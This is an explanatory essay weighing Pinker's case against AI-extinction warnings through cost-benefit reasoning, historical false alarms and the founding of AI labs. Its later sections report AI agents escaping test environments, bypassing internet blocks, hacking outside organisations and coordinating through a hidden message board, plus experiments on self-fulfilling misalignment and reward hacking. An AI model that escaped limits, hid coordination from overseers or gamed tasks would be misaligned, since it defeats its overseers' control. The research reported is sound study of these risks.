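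A well-known subject can still receive little practical work. The state committees said nothing about AI pursuing its own goals, even though their constituents had heard of it. Spending is also hard to compare because people disagree about what counts as safety work. Stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous advice is safety work in one sense, but in Pinker's view it is just part of building a product properly. AI safety looks well funded if all such work is counted, and much less so if only research on controlling superintelligence is.

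Spending on building AI matters too. Migineishvili and colleagues report about $100 billion of private investment in American AI in 2024, roughly five hundred times the total that the ten foundations promised for work on present harms. If spending on safety grew fivefold while investment in AI grew tenfold, the formula implies that the next dollar for safety would do a fifth of the good it used to, provided *k* stayed the same. But *k* has probably changed, since more powerful systems in more hands make the problem larger. Safety work would then be less neglected than before but further behind AI development.

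The field's growth therefore weakens the general case that defenders made in 2018. They can no longer assume that one more researcher or donor makes a large difference just because the subject is AI risk. They need to say which work still has too few people. Another technical paper may add little when hundreds appear every year, but a state committee might have nobody to advise it on AI systems that resist control.

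The field is larger than when Pinker first complained of diversion, so it could now be taking more money and people from other problems. But he now takes some dangers from AI seriously, such as bioterrorism, and the researchers who test for them often work in the same organisations as those who study extinction, sometimes on the same experiments. He would need to separate the two kinds of work before he could say how much of the budget is wasted.

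## Which costs more, a false alarm or a missed warning?

Worrying about the wrong danger wastes money and talent, and Pinker argues that a false alarm can also kill people. Existential risk researchers reply that ignoring a true warning can kill far more. History contains examples of both, so a government can't rely on either argument to decide how to respond to an uncertain warning. It has to decide from rough estimates of how likely the disaster is, how much a response would help and how much harm the response would do.

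### A rule for deciding

Cost-benefit analysis combines these estimates in one rule. Acting on a warning is worthwhile if

p × r × L > C + F

- *p* is the chance of the disaster if nobody acts.
- *r* is the share of that chance that the action removes.
- *L* is the loss if the disaster happens.
- *C* is the cost of acting.
- *F* is the harm that the response does, such as deaths in a war fought to remove a threat.

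Here is an example with invented figures. A government hears that there is a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. It has a plan that would remove a fifth of the risk, so the expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.2 × $10 trillion, or $40 billion. The plan costs $15 billion. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the harm it does:

| | F = $10 billion | F = $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | $40 billion | $40 billion |
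| Cost plus harm | $25 billion | $45 billion |
| Net result | gain of $15 billion | loss of $5 billion |
| Lowest *p* at which acting pays | 1.25% | 2.25% |

Pinker argues that people who warn of disaster forget *F*. If the government in the example forgot it, the plan would seem to gain $25 billion in either case. His critics argue that he forgets *L*. Someone who thought the disaster would cost only $1 trillion would put the benefit at $4 billion and reject the plan even if it did no harm.

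The last row of the table shows why such disputes are hard to settle. The right decision can depend on whether *p* is 1 or 2 per cent, and nobody can measure that difference for a disaster that has never happened.

A false alarm also isn't always a mistake. If *p* is 2 per cent, one in fifty such dangers will lead to disaster, on average. With *F* at $10 billion, acting on all fifty costs $1.25 trillion, and forty-nine times out of fifty acting will look like a waste. But it cuts the expected loss by a fifth, from $10 trillion to $8 trillion. With *F* at $30 billion, acting on all fifty costs $2.25 trillion, which is more than the expected saving of $2 trillion. So we can't judge a policy of heeding warnings by counting how many of them came to nothing.

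American weather forecasters regularly make this choice. About three-quarters of their tornado warnings have been false alarms, but they keep issuing them because half an hour in a cellar is a minor inconvenience and a tornado can kill. But the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in places where a larger share of warnings had been false. A typical increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths, presumably because people had stopped taking shelter. If predictions of the end of the world reduce trust in the same way, the lost trust should be counted in *F*.

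Both sides say less about *r* than about *p* and *L*, although it matters as much. If nobody can do anything about a danger, *r* is zero, and so is the benefit of acting. A warning that offers no remedy may therefore do harm without any benefit, unless it leads someone to look for a remedy.

### Alarms that did more harm than good

Iraq is Pinker's clearest example of a harmful alarm. He quotes President George W. Bush, who said the United States could not wait for final proof that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear weapon, because the proof might come as "a mushroom cloud". American forces invaded in March 2003, and their inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear programme. Nearly 4,500 American soldiers died in Iraq, and the Iraq Body Count project has recorded around 200,000 violent civilian deaths.

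Bush's argument treats a small chance of an enormous loss as sufficient reason to act, and ignores the possible consequences of acting. It also rules out the cheapest response, which was to continue inspections. United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 and had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. A few more months of inspections would have cost little, harmed hardly anyone and given a much better estimate of *p*. A government should choose the response with the largest net benefit, but an alarming warning can make people forget to compare the options.

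Iraq is less useful as evidence about existential-risk researchers. The warning came from a government that claimed to have secret intelligence, and the feared attack would have killed many people without threatening the species. Historians also disagree about how far fear of these weapons caused the war and how far it served to justify a war some officials wanted anyway. If they wanted it anyway, the alarm still did harm by making it easier to win support for the war, but less harm than Pinker's example implies.

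The retreat from nuclear power was slower and involved no deception. In the conversation published by the Future of Life Institute, Pinker noted that the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania killed nobody, and said that the deaths at Fukushima in Japan came from a botched evacuation. Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors in 2011 in response to Fukushima, and coal and gas plants replaced much of the lost electricity. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. These deaths belong in *F*, but they are easy to overlook because nobody can tell which patients with lung disease would otherwise have lived.

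*F* depended on what replaced the reactors. If Germany could have replaced them with wind and solar power straight away, closing them would have caused few deaths from pollution. Russell blamed the nuclear industry's decline on its own neglect of the risks. He thought Germany, Italy and Spain were giving up nuclear power because they had concluded that they could not run it safely in practice, although it was possible in theory. On his view, heeding the engineers' warnings earlier might have prevented the public's alarm.

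Pinker's third example is genetically modified crops. Rees (2021) notes in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, a *New Statesman* article he wrote with Pinker, that more than 300 million Americans have eaten such crops for two decades without harm, while the European Union still severely restricts them. The two men add that people once recoiled from vaccination, anaesthesia, blood transfusions and in-vitro fertilisation, all now ordinary medicine. Unease about something new is therefore a poor guide to whether it is wrong. But their list contains only innovations that turned out well. One could list as many products that people trusted for too long, such as asbestos, leaded petrol and thalidomide.

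The warning about the millennium bug falls somewhere between a false alarm and a success. According to *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, the US Senate's final report found that the repairs had averted a crisis but had perhaps cost 30 per cent more than necessary.

None of these alarms was about human extinction, but they show that *F* can be very large. In each case the harm came from a particular response, such as an invasion or the closure of working reactors, and people could have taken the same warning seriously but responded differently.

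### Warnings that people ignored or heeded late

People have made both kinds of error about fossil fuels. In the 1970s many worried that petroleum would run out, and Pinker told Russell that the problem has turned out to be too much of it. Russell pointed out that people had warned about the damage from fossil fuels a hundred years ago and nobody took them seriously. He compared the industry to a badly designed AI that pursues profit, ignores everything else and outwits everyone who objects. Pinker thought the explanation was simply that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. Either way, the warning about scarcity got more attention than the more important warning about harm to the climate.

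COVID-19 is a better test of what fear of panic can do, because governments had to decide within weeks. Chinese officials reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. Most Western governments did little in February to prepare. During those weeks, several prominent people were more worried about an overreaction than about the virus.

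The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in a Bloomberg column on 28 February 2020 that many people were more frightened of the coronavirus than they had any reason to be. He blamed "probability neglect", the habit of focusing on how bad an outcome would be and ignoring how unlikely it is. This bias is real, and Pinker uses similar ones to explain fear of AI, but pointing it out couldn't establish how dangerous the virus was. Four weeks later, with better figures, Sunstein used cost-benefit analysis to defend strict measures against it.

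In February 2020 President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the coronavirus was deadlier than flu, and in March he said that he had wanted to play it down publicly to avoid creating a panic. Sociologists who study disasters have found since the 1950s that mass panic is rare, so he was probably avoiding a small harm at the risk of a very large one.

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, head of the World Health Organization, handled the same worry better. When he called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, he said that careless use of the word could cause "unreasonable fear, or unjustified acceptance that the fight is over". The second of these dangers is the fatalism Pinker warns about. Tedros gave the warning anyway, and added that every country could still change the course of the pandemic.

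Delay was dangerous because the virus spread exponentially. If cases double every three days, a government that waits twelve days faces an outbreak sixteen times as large. In May 2020 Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University used a model of the epidemic to estimate that introducing the same restrictions one week earlier would have prevented about 55 per cent of the deaths reported in the United States by 3 May. They assumed that people would have complied just as well a week earlier, when fewer of them knew anyone who was ill, so the true figure may be lower.

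The pandemic also supports Pinker, because some later responses did lasting harm. Many schools stayed closed for months after others had reopened safely, and their pupils fell behind. But part of this harm resulted from the missed warning. A country that tests and traces a few hundred cases may avoid closing its schools, while one that waits until its hospitals are full has only drastic measures left. Heeding a warning late can therefore increase both *L* and *F*.

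### The bet between Rees and Pinker

COVID-19 also complicated a bet about whether this kind of warning was exaggerated. Rees had written in 2002 about the danger that biotechnology would let small groups, or even one person, cause a catastrophe. On the website Long Bets, he predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting before the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Pinker took the other side in 2017. The loser would pay $400 to charity, and Rees said he fervently hoped to lose.

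Pinker argued that if such a specific and extreme event has never happened before, the odds are against it. Few people want senseless destruction, he reasoned, and only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous virus. He added that complicated plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence and betrayal. Rees replied that in biotechnology, as in finance, a single sudden loss can wipe out many years of steady gains. Averages are misleading because most of the risk comes from rare, extreme events. Pinker's reasoning about how few people could carry out an attack also didn't rule out an accident in a laboratory with skilled and well-meaning staff.

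Then the pandemic killed far more people than the bet required. Natural outbreaks didn't count, so the winner depended on whether the virus had jumped from an animal or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan that studied similar viruses. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men agreed at once that the evidence was too weak to settle the bet and postponed the decision.

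Pinker and Rees had agreed in 2022 to settle their bet by the end of 2024. Rees would win if at least two of eleven named public health agencies had said by then that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. None had when the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, wrote about the bet in *The Spectator* in December 2024. Ridley, who believes the virus did leak, thought Pinker was about to win a bet he deserved to lose. Pinker expected to win, although he put the chance of a leak at 0.6. In *Betting men*, a letter to the magazine, Pinker (2024) explained that he and Rees had adopted the criterion from the forecasting website Metaculus because a bet needs a fixed test and a deadline. He agreed that winning would not answer the scientific question.

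The deadline has passed, and under the terms of the bet Pinker should have won, though neither man seems to have announced that the money was paid. The origin of the virus is still in dispute. In August 2026 Scott Alexander reported in *Open Thread 446* that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, still favoured a natural origin at about the same rate as two years earlier. Alexander had won $250,000 by betting on this outcome.

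Even a clear result would have been little help in deciding whether to heed Rees. At even odds, he should expect to win only if the disaster is more likely than not, but under the decision rule a warning can be worth acting on at a much lower probability. If there had been a 10 per cent chance of a million casualties and a cheap way to halve that chance, the warning would have been worth acting on, even though Rees would have lost the bet nine times out of ten.

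Despite their bet, the two men both thought that the world had been underprepared for COVID-19 and that laboratories handling lethal pathogens might need better security and independent monitoring. They pointed out that a British laboratory at Pirbright had caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007. Better security and monitoring make sense whether or not the virus came from Wuhan's laboratory. Vora (2026), in *Forget about COVID-19's origins*, similarly argues that American politicians' dispute over the origin is getting in the way of preventing the next pandemic.

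Rees is also more alert to *F* than Pinker's picture of him as a catastrophist suggests. He told Ridley that he hoped nobody would ever find out what had happened in Wuhan, because finding a villain would worsen relations between the United States and China. Rees and Pinker warned in their joint article that proof of a leak could turn people against science and lead to crippling regulation. If they are right, even a true account of a disaster can do harm. But hiding the truth also does harm, because people who don't know how a disaster happened will find it harder to prevent the next one.

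### Killer gerbils and tiny probabilities

For extinction, *L* is so large that it can outweigh everything else in the rule. Some researchers include people who might live in the future in the loss, which can make it practically infinite. Pinker objects that *p* then stops mattering, because any chance above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, justifies any expense. Logic alone can't rule out even his toxic killer gerbils, so by this argument we would have to devote some brainpower to stopping them.

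Pinker is right about the infinite version of the argument. A programme to prevent the gerbils also has some tiny chance of ending the world, perhaps by creating them in a laboratory. Acting and not acting then both risk an infinite loss, so the rule can't be used to choose between them.

The same point matters for realistic proposals, because a response to one existential risk can increase another. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war, to stop dangerous AI training. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a policy reduced the chance of extinction from AI by one percentage point but raised the chance of extinction from nuclear war by two. The policy would then make extinction more likely. Since *F* may include the same loss as *L*, a large *L* is no reason to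 ignore *F*.

Russell replied that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, while nobody spends anything on breeding killer gerbils. That spending is a reason to think that *p* is more than a mere logical possibility, because people are trying to build the powerful systems that the warning is about. It also means that *r* could be more than zero, because people can change what they are building. However, Russell doesn't say how large *p* is, and companies could spend a fortune on something that turns out to be safe.

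Other critics reply that the researchers' own estimates are far from tiny. The Oxford survey that Torres cited, of people who had chosen to study the subject, had a median estimate of 19 per cent for extinction by 2100. A larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, rewarded 169 specialists and superforecasters for accuracy and good arguments. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at about 1 per cent.

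If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, some effort to reduce it is justified even without counting infinite losses or unborn generations. With eight billion people alive, a measure that cut that risk by a hundredth would save 800,000 lives on average. If the risk were one in a billion, the same measure would save less than a tenth of a life. The risk from Pinker's gerbils belongs in the one-in-a-billion category, so the dispute is mainly about whether the risk from AI does too.

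The tournament results so far give no reason to prefer the 6 per cent forecast to the 1 per cent one. The organisers hoped to find out whether people who predict the near future well give different long-term forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Predicting the next three years may also take a different skill from predicting the end of the century.

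Some critics think that all such figures are too high. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, one of a series of posts making this case, notes that the fossil record contains only one confirmed extinction of a mammal by disease, a species of rat on Christmas Island. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates the post examines, agrees that the fossil record rules out a high risk of extinction from natural causes, and puts the limit at 0.1 per cent per century. The record is good evidence about natural plagues, but it is much weaker evidence about a virus designed to spread and no evidence about AI.

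Events in 2026 have made AI harder to compare with gerbils. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company disclosed that the agents had created a secret message board to coordinate their hacking. *Open Thread 446* mentions this case and two others. One of Meta's AI systems hacked an outside company, and the Chinese developer Moonshot reported that a system had escaped its restricted test environment. None of these incidents came close to killing everyone, and they don't establish the value of *p*. But AI systems have now broken out of the limits their makers set, which Pinker used to treat as science fiction. Extinction may still be very unlikely, but it no longer makes sense to call the whole danger exotic.

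### When planning for the worst leaves people less safe

The most developed recent version of the false-alarm argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because hospitals, banks and factories are slow to reorganise their work around a new technology. That would leave people time to notice problems and stay in control. They also think nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They prefer policies that would do reasonably well whether or not the worst fears come true.

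Narayanan and Kapoor think many policies designed for the worst case fail this test. The possibility that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone seems to justify allowing only a few licensed companies to build powerful systems, and forbidding anyone to publish a model that others can run themselves. They call this approach nonproliferation, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt it would work for long, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of building a given system keeps falling.

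They also think it would reduce resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. If every hospital in a country depended on one of three licensed AI systems, a flaw in one system could disrupt a third of the hospitals on the same day. Independent researchers who might have found the flaw would have no access to the system, and small firms that might have sold the hospitals something safer would have no licence. Criminals could use a stolen or foreign model to search the hospitals' software for weaknesses, while the staff defending it would have nothing as good.

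In the rule, *F* includes the protection that people lose against ordinary dangers, and *r* is small because nonproliferation won't hold. This argument is stronger than the comparison with Iraq because it is about laws that people have proposed for AI, and because even a calm, well-meaning legislature could make the mistake.

Critics have attacked its assumption that there will be plenty of time. Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions' approval. Actual use may therefore be spreading rapidly even where official adoption is slow. The companies that build AI also use it in their own research, where no hospital board or bank regulator slows them down.

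More fundamentally, resilience depends on surviving the first disaster. Cars became safer because engineers and governments learned from crashes, each of which left nearly everyone alive. The same approach could work for AI that gives bad medical advice or helps criminals steal money. It would fail for a disaster that killed everyone or left people unable to regain control. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that resilience also makes such disasters less likely, since an AI system can't break in through a weakness that somebody has already repaired. That is a good answer if defenders keep up with attackers, which nobody can guarantee.

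Their argument applies to some responses much more than others. A permanent ban on publishing models could do the damage they describe. A rule that gave hospitals and software companies a new system a few months before everyone else would also restrict access, but it could make them more resilient. Compulsory incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers have a small *F* and would be useful even if AI is an ordinary technology. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour such measures. Someone who thinks extinction fairly likely can support them because they would improve the estimate of *p* before a government had to decide on anything as drastic as a worldwide ban.

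## Can a warning help to cause what it warns of?

A warning can also help cause the danger it describes, even if nobody despairs. A government that fears weapons its rival doesn't have may build more of its own, and the rival may respond by building those weapons. Pinker's example is the "missile gap" of about 1960. Critics make a similar charge about AI, because some of the people who feared it most founded or funded the companies building it.

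### Hundreds of missiles, or four

In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles than the United States. A surprise attack might then destroy so many American bombers on the ground that the country could not hit back. *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a discussion among historians and a former intelligence officer at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library, traces the fear to an earlier mistake about bombers. At an air show in 1955, Soviet pilots flew the same aircraft past repeatedly, and foreign officers counted them as new aircraft each time. American analysts came to expect 500 Soviet bombers. When CIA economists showed that Soviet factories could not be producing that many, analysts decided that the Soviets must be building missiles instead, and kept the number at 500.

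By 1960 the forecasts were lower, but the agencies still disagreed widely. The table compares the number of missiles they expected the Soviets to have ready on launchers with later figures. The 1960 forecasts come from two declassified documents, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* and *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The revised estimate comes from the same office's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

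| Who made the estimate, and when | For 1961 | For 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Later figures | 4 | 105–120 |

The figure of four missiles comes from historians. The last figure for 1963 is another American estimate, made that October. The Air Force rejected the joint estimate of September 1961 and still thought the Soviets had about 50.

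In August 1960 the agencies admitted that they could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the known test range. The Army's head of intelligence thought this was important evidence and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". But as Day explains in *Of myths and missiles*, American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and Air Force generals insisted that the missiles could be in the rest. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made the generals' claim more believable by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

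The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* blames the way the agencies made their forecasts. Until 1960 they mostly projected how many missiles the Soviets could build rather than how many they probably would. The Air Force also stood to gain from a high estimate, since it would operate most of the new American missiles.

### How far the false estimate drove the arms race

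Pinker says that fear of the gap "set off" the arms race. The American build-up was enormous. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech of September 1967, Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers.

However, the government learned of the mistake before it built most of these missiles. McNamara told WGBH, in *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, that he found out within about four weeks of taking office in January 1961. The gap was in America's favour, with about 6,000 strategic warheads against the Soviet Union's 300. The first Minuteman missiles did not go on alert until October 1962.

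McNamara also wanted missiles because they were faster than bombers and nobody had a defence against them. He was extremely cautious as well. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) reproduces part of a December 1962 conversation in which he advised President Kennedy to buy twice as many weapons as any reasonable person would consider necessary.

Politics also affected the size of the missile force. Eisenhower had once thought that 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough, while the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers wanted 10,000 Minutemen. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and many members of Congress still wanted a large force. The historian Tim Naftali said at the Kennedy Library that Kennedy asked McNamara why they had to buy so many when the Soviets had so few. The answer was that nobody wanted to risk the Soviets starting a major programme and being ahead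 in four years. The fear of a future gap therefore remained even though the estimate of a current one had been wrong.

Historians also disagree about whether the Soviets were reacting to the American missiles. Kaplan said at the Kennedy Library that the American build-up may have spurred them to match it, but that others think they would have built as many anyway. Some evidence supports the second view. Khrushchev had decided in late 1959 to invest in missiles and cut conventional forces, and the American estimate of September 1961 describes a second generation of Soviet missiles already in testing. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, but that doesn't show which side's fear was responsible.

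The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) rejected the idea that exaggerated fear drove an arms race. He pointed out that after the three years or so of the missile gap, American analysts underestimated Soviet forces for much longer. He added that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen steeply from its high level of 1956 to 1961. This counts against a theory in which overestimates keep driving spending up. But spending was highest in the years when Americans feared the two imaginary gaps, so his figures don't rule out that the original alarm raised it.

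Correcting the mistake was also dangerous. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy announced publicly that the United States was ahead. Naftali thinks Khrushchev, whose bluff had failed, then tried to deter the Americans by putting pressure on them around the world, and that this led to the Cuban missile crisis. If he is right, a government that has frightened itself by mistake also has to be careful how it admits the mistake.

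The false estimate probably made the American force larger and politically harder to cut. But Pinker goes too far in saying that the missile gap set off the race, because the two countries were already competing and the Eisenhower administration had started the missile programmes. The missile gap was also a warning about a rival, not about the weapons themselves, which is the distinction Freitas-Groff drew in his reply to Pinker.

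### Fear and the founding of AI companies

The founders of the leading AI companies heard both kinds of warning. They came to believe that powerful AI could be disastrous and that somebody less careful might build it first.

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, is the earliest example. Its co-founder Shane Legg said in 2011 that AI was the risk that worried him most this century. He and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of their first major investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped organise. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested in DeepMind after Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded him of the danger. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round.

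The evidence about OpenAI is more direct. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk, who had been warning publicly that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December, and Musk gave it tens of millions of dollars. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, told Musk by email that he too feared Hassabis could use AI to become a dictator. Both emails became public when Musk later sued OpenAI.

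*Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a discussion on LessWrong, links to a February 2023 post in which Altman also said that Yudkowsky, the best-known prophet of AI catastrophe, had probably done more than anyone to speed up the development of human-level AI. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind to get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The history of DeepMind's funding supports part of this account, though Altman may also have enjoyed teasing an opponent.

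Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. In a 2023 statement on safety, they wrote that AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and that they were not confident it would go well. They thought that researchers could study some of the dangers only in the most capable models, and that a company devoted to safety therefore had to build such models.

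The reasoning that these founders share runs roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whatever we do.
2. Some of the people who might build it would be careless or would abuse it.
3. We would be more careful.
4. We should therefore build it ourselves, or at least stay close to the front.

The first premise is fatalistic about whether AI will arrive, but not about how it will turn out. Pinker expected fatalists to do nothing, but these founders went to work, and their competition made the premise more credible to everyone else. Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build such a machine until people knew how to control it. But ambitious people also heard in his warnings that AI might soon be the most powerful technology in history, and they could believe this while ignoring his advice.

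We can't be sure how sincere the founders were. Musk claimed in his lawsuit that Altman had exploited his fears to win his support. If Altman did, the warnings still helped to raise the money.

The main reply is that the technology would have come anyway. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto made the breakthrough in image recognition that revived neural networks. In 2017, a Google team working on translation published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Neither advance depended on a company founded out of fear of AI. Google, Facebook and Chinese firms also had commercial reasons to invest.

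This is convincing about whether powerful AI would have arrived, but less so about when. OpenAI was unusually willing to spend heavily on larger language models, and its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed Google and others to hurry out their own products. If frightened founders brought the technology forward by even two or three years, researchers had less time to learn how to control it. But companies without such founders might have spent less on safety. Nobody can observe how the 2010s would have gone without these companies, so the size of either effect is a guess.

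The LessWrong discussion also lists a newer example that is more like the missile gap. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted superintelligence within the decade and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Someone who accepts that warning has a strong reason to speed up AI development.

### Warnings and incidents in 2026

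Warnings can also lead people to hold back. The pause letter of 2023 had little success, since no leading company stopped training its models because of it. In February 2026 Anthropic even weakened its own promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, saying that it would no longer do so unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Later that year, however, AI companies interrupted their work several times:

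| When | What the company did | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI paused internal work on its GPT-6 Astra model that did not meet stricter controls | OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached its "critical" level of danger |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
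| August | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three real organisations during tests |
| Late September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools | An agent had got round a block on internet access during training |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits |

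Accounts differ on why OpenAI paused training in September. OpenAI's report cited the agent that bypassed the block, while the Associated Press linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Either way, the company was responding to something its agents had done.

Three of the five steps followed actual incidents. The other two followed findings about a model before its general release, and warnings deserve more of the credit for these. OpenAI looks for a "critical" level of danger because it adopted danger thresholds in 2023, after years of argument about what such systems might do. Earlier warnings may also have influenced how companies reacted to the incidents, though nobody can measure that influence. Without them, managers might have treated the attack on Hugging Face as an ordinary security fault, repaired it and carried on training.

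Industry employees also called for restraint that year in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and that the companies coordinate their pace. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's essay came too late to explain the pauses in August. The letter may have made managers more willing to stop, but each pause had a more specific cause, either an event or a test result. This fits Pinker's preference for ordinary safety engineering better than it fits the hope that talk of extinction will make companies stop.

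### Do stories about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including science fiction about murderous computers and essays on how AI might deceive its makers. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model draws on the descriptions of AI in that text. If most of them show AI behaving badly, the model might behave badly too.

The researcher Alex Turner, who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, called this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means that a system acts against its makers' intentions. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), he proposed measuring the effect on existing models, comparing remedies on a small scale and then having an AI company try them on a large one. He wanted companies to act quickly if the tests confirmed his suspicion, but Transformer's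 *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as calling the idea still "pretty hypothetical".

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, carried out the first controlled test. They trained four versions of a language model from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, which makes it far smaller than the leading commercial systems. All four learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but the text about AI differed:

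- One version learned from ordinary web text.
- Another learned from the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The filter flagged about 9 per cent of the documents.
- A third learned from ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems misbehave. These made up about 1 per cent of the total.
- The last learned from ordinary text plus a similar amount about AI systems that behave well in dangerous situations.

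The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Claude, Anthropic's model, had written the scenarios from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The invented documents dealt with situations like those in the article scenarios, but the researchers wrote none for the textbook scenarios, so the textbook scenarios test whether what the models learned carried over to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

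| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

What a model read about AI clearly affected its answers, but the bad examples had a much smaller effect than the good ones. They raised the share of misaligned answers by 6 percentage points on questions close to the documents, and not at all on the others. A model that picked at random would give the misaligned answer 50 per cent of the time, so even a share of 51 per cent may reflect random choice more than a preference for misaligned answers.

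The filtered model is better evidence that existing text about AI makes models worse. But the filter removed general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines as well as serious warnings, so the experiment can't show how much the warnings contributed. A single essay could hardly matter either way, because the researchers added about 5 billion tokens of invented text in the main stage of training, roughly as much as 40,000 books.

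After this stage, developers train the model further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, which researchers call post-training. When Tice and colleagues did this, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Post-training more than undid the harm, possibly because a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But some of the harm survived when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of the first stage.

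The good examples had a more lasting effect. After post-training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Training on the good examples also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

These results may not hold for commercial systems. In the tests, models chose between two written answers, which is very different from working for hours with access to a computer. The researchers could afford to train each version only once. Their post-training was also simpler than what large companies use, and its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not deception by the model. An earlier experiment at Anthropic, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), gives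 the results some independent support. A model trained on documents that merely discussed cheating at tasks cheated more often, but later training removed the worst cheating.

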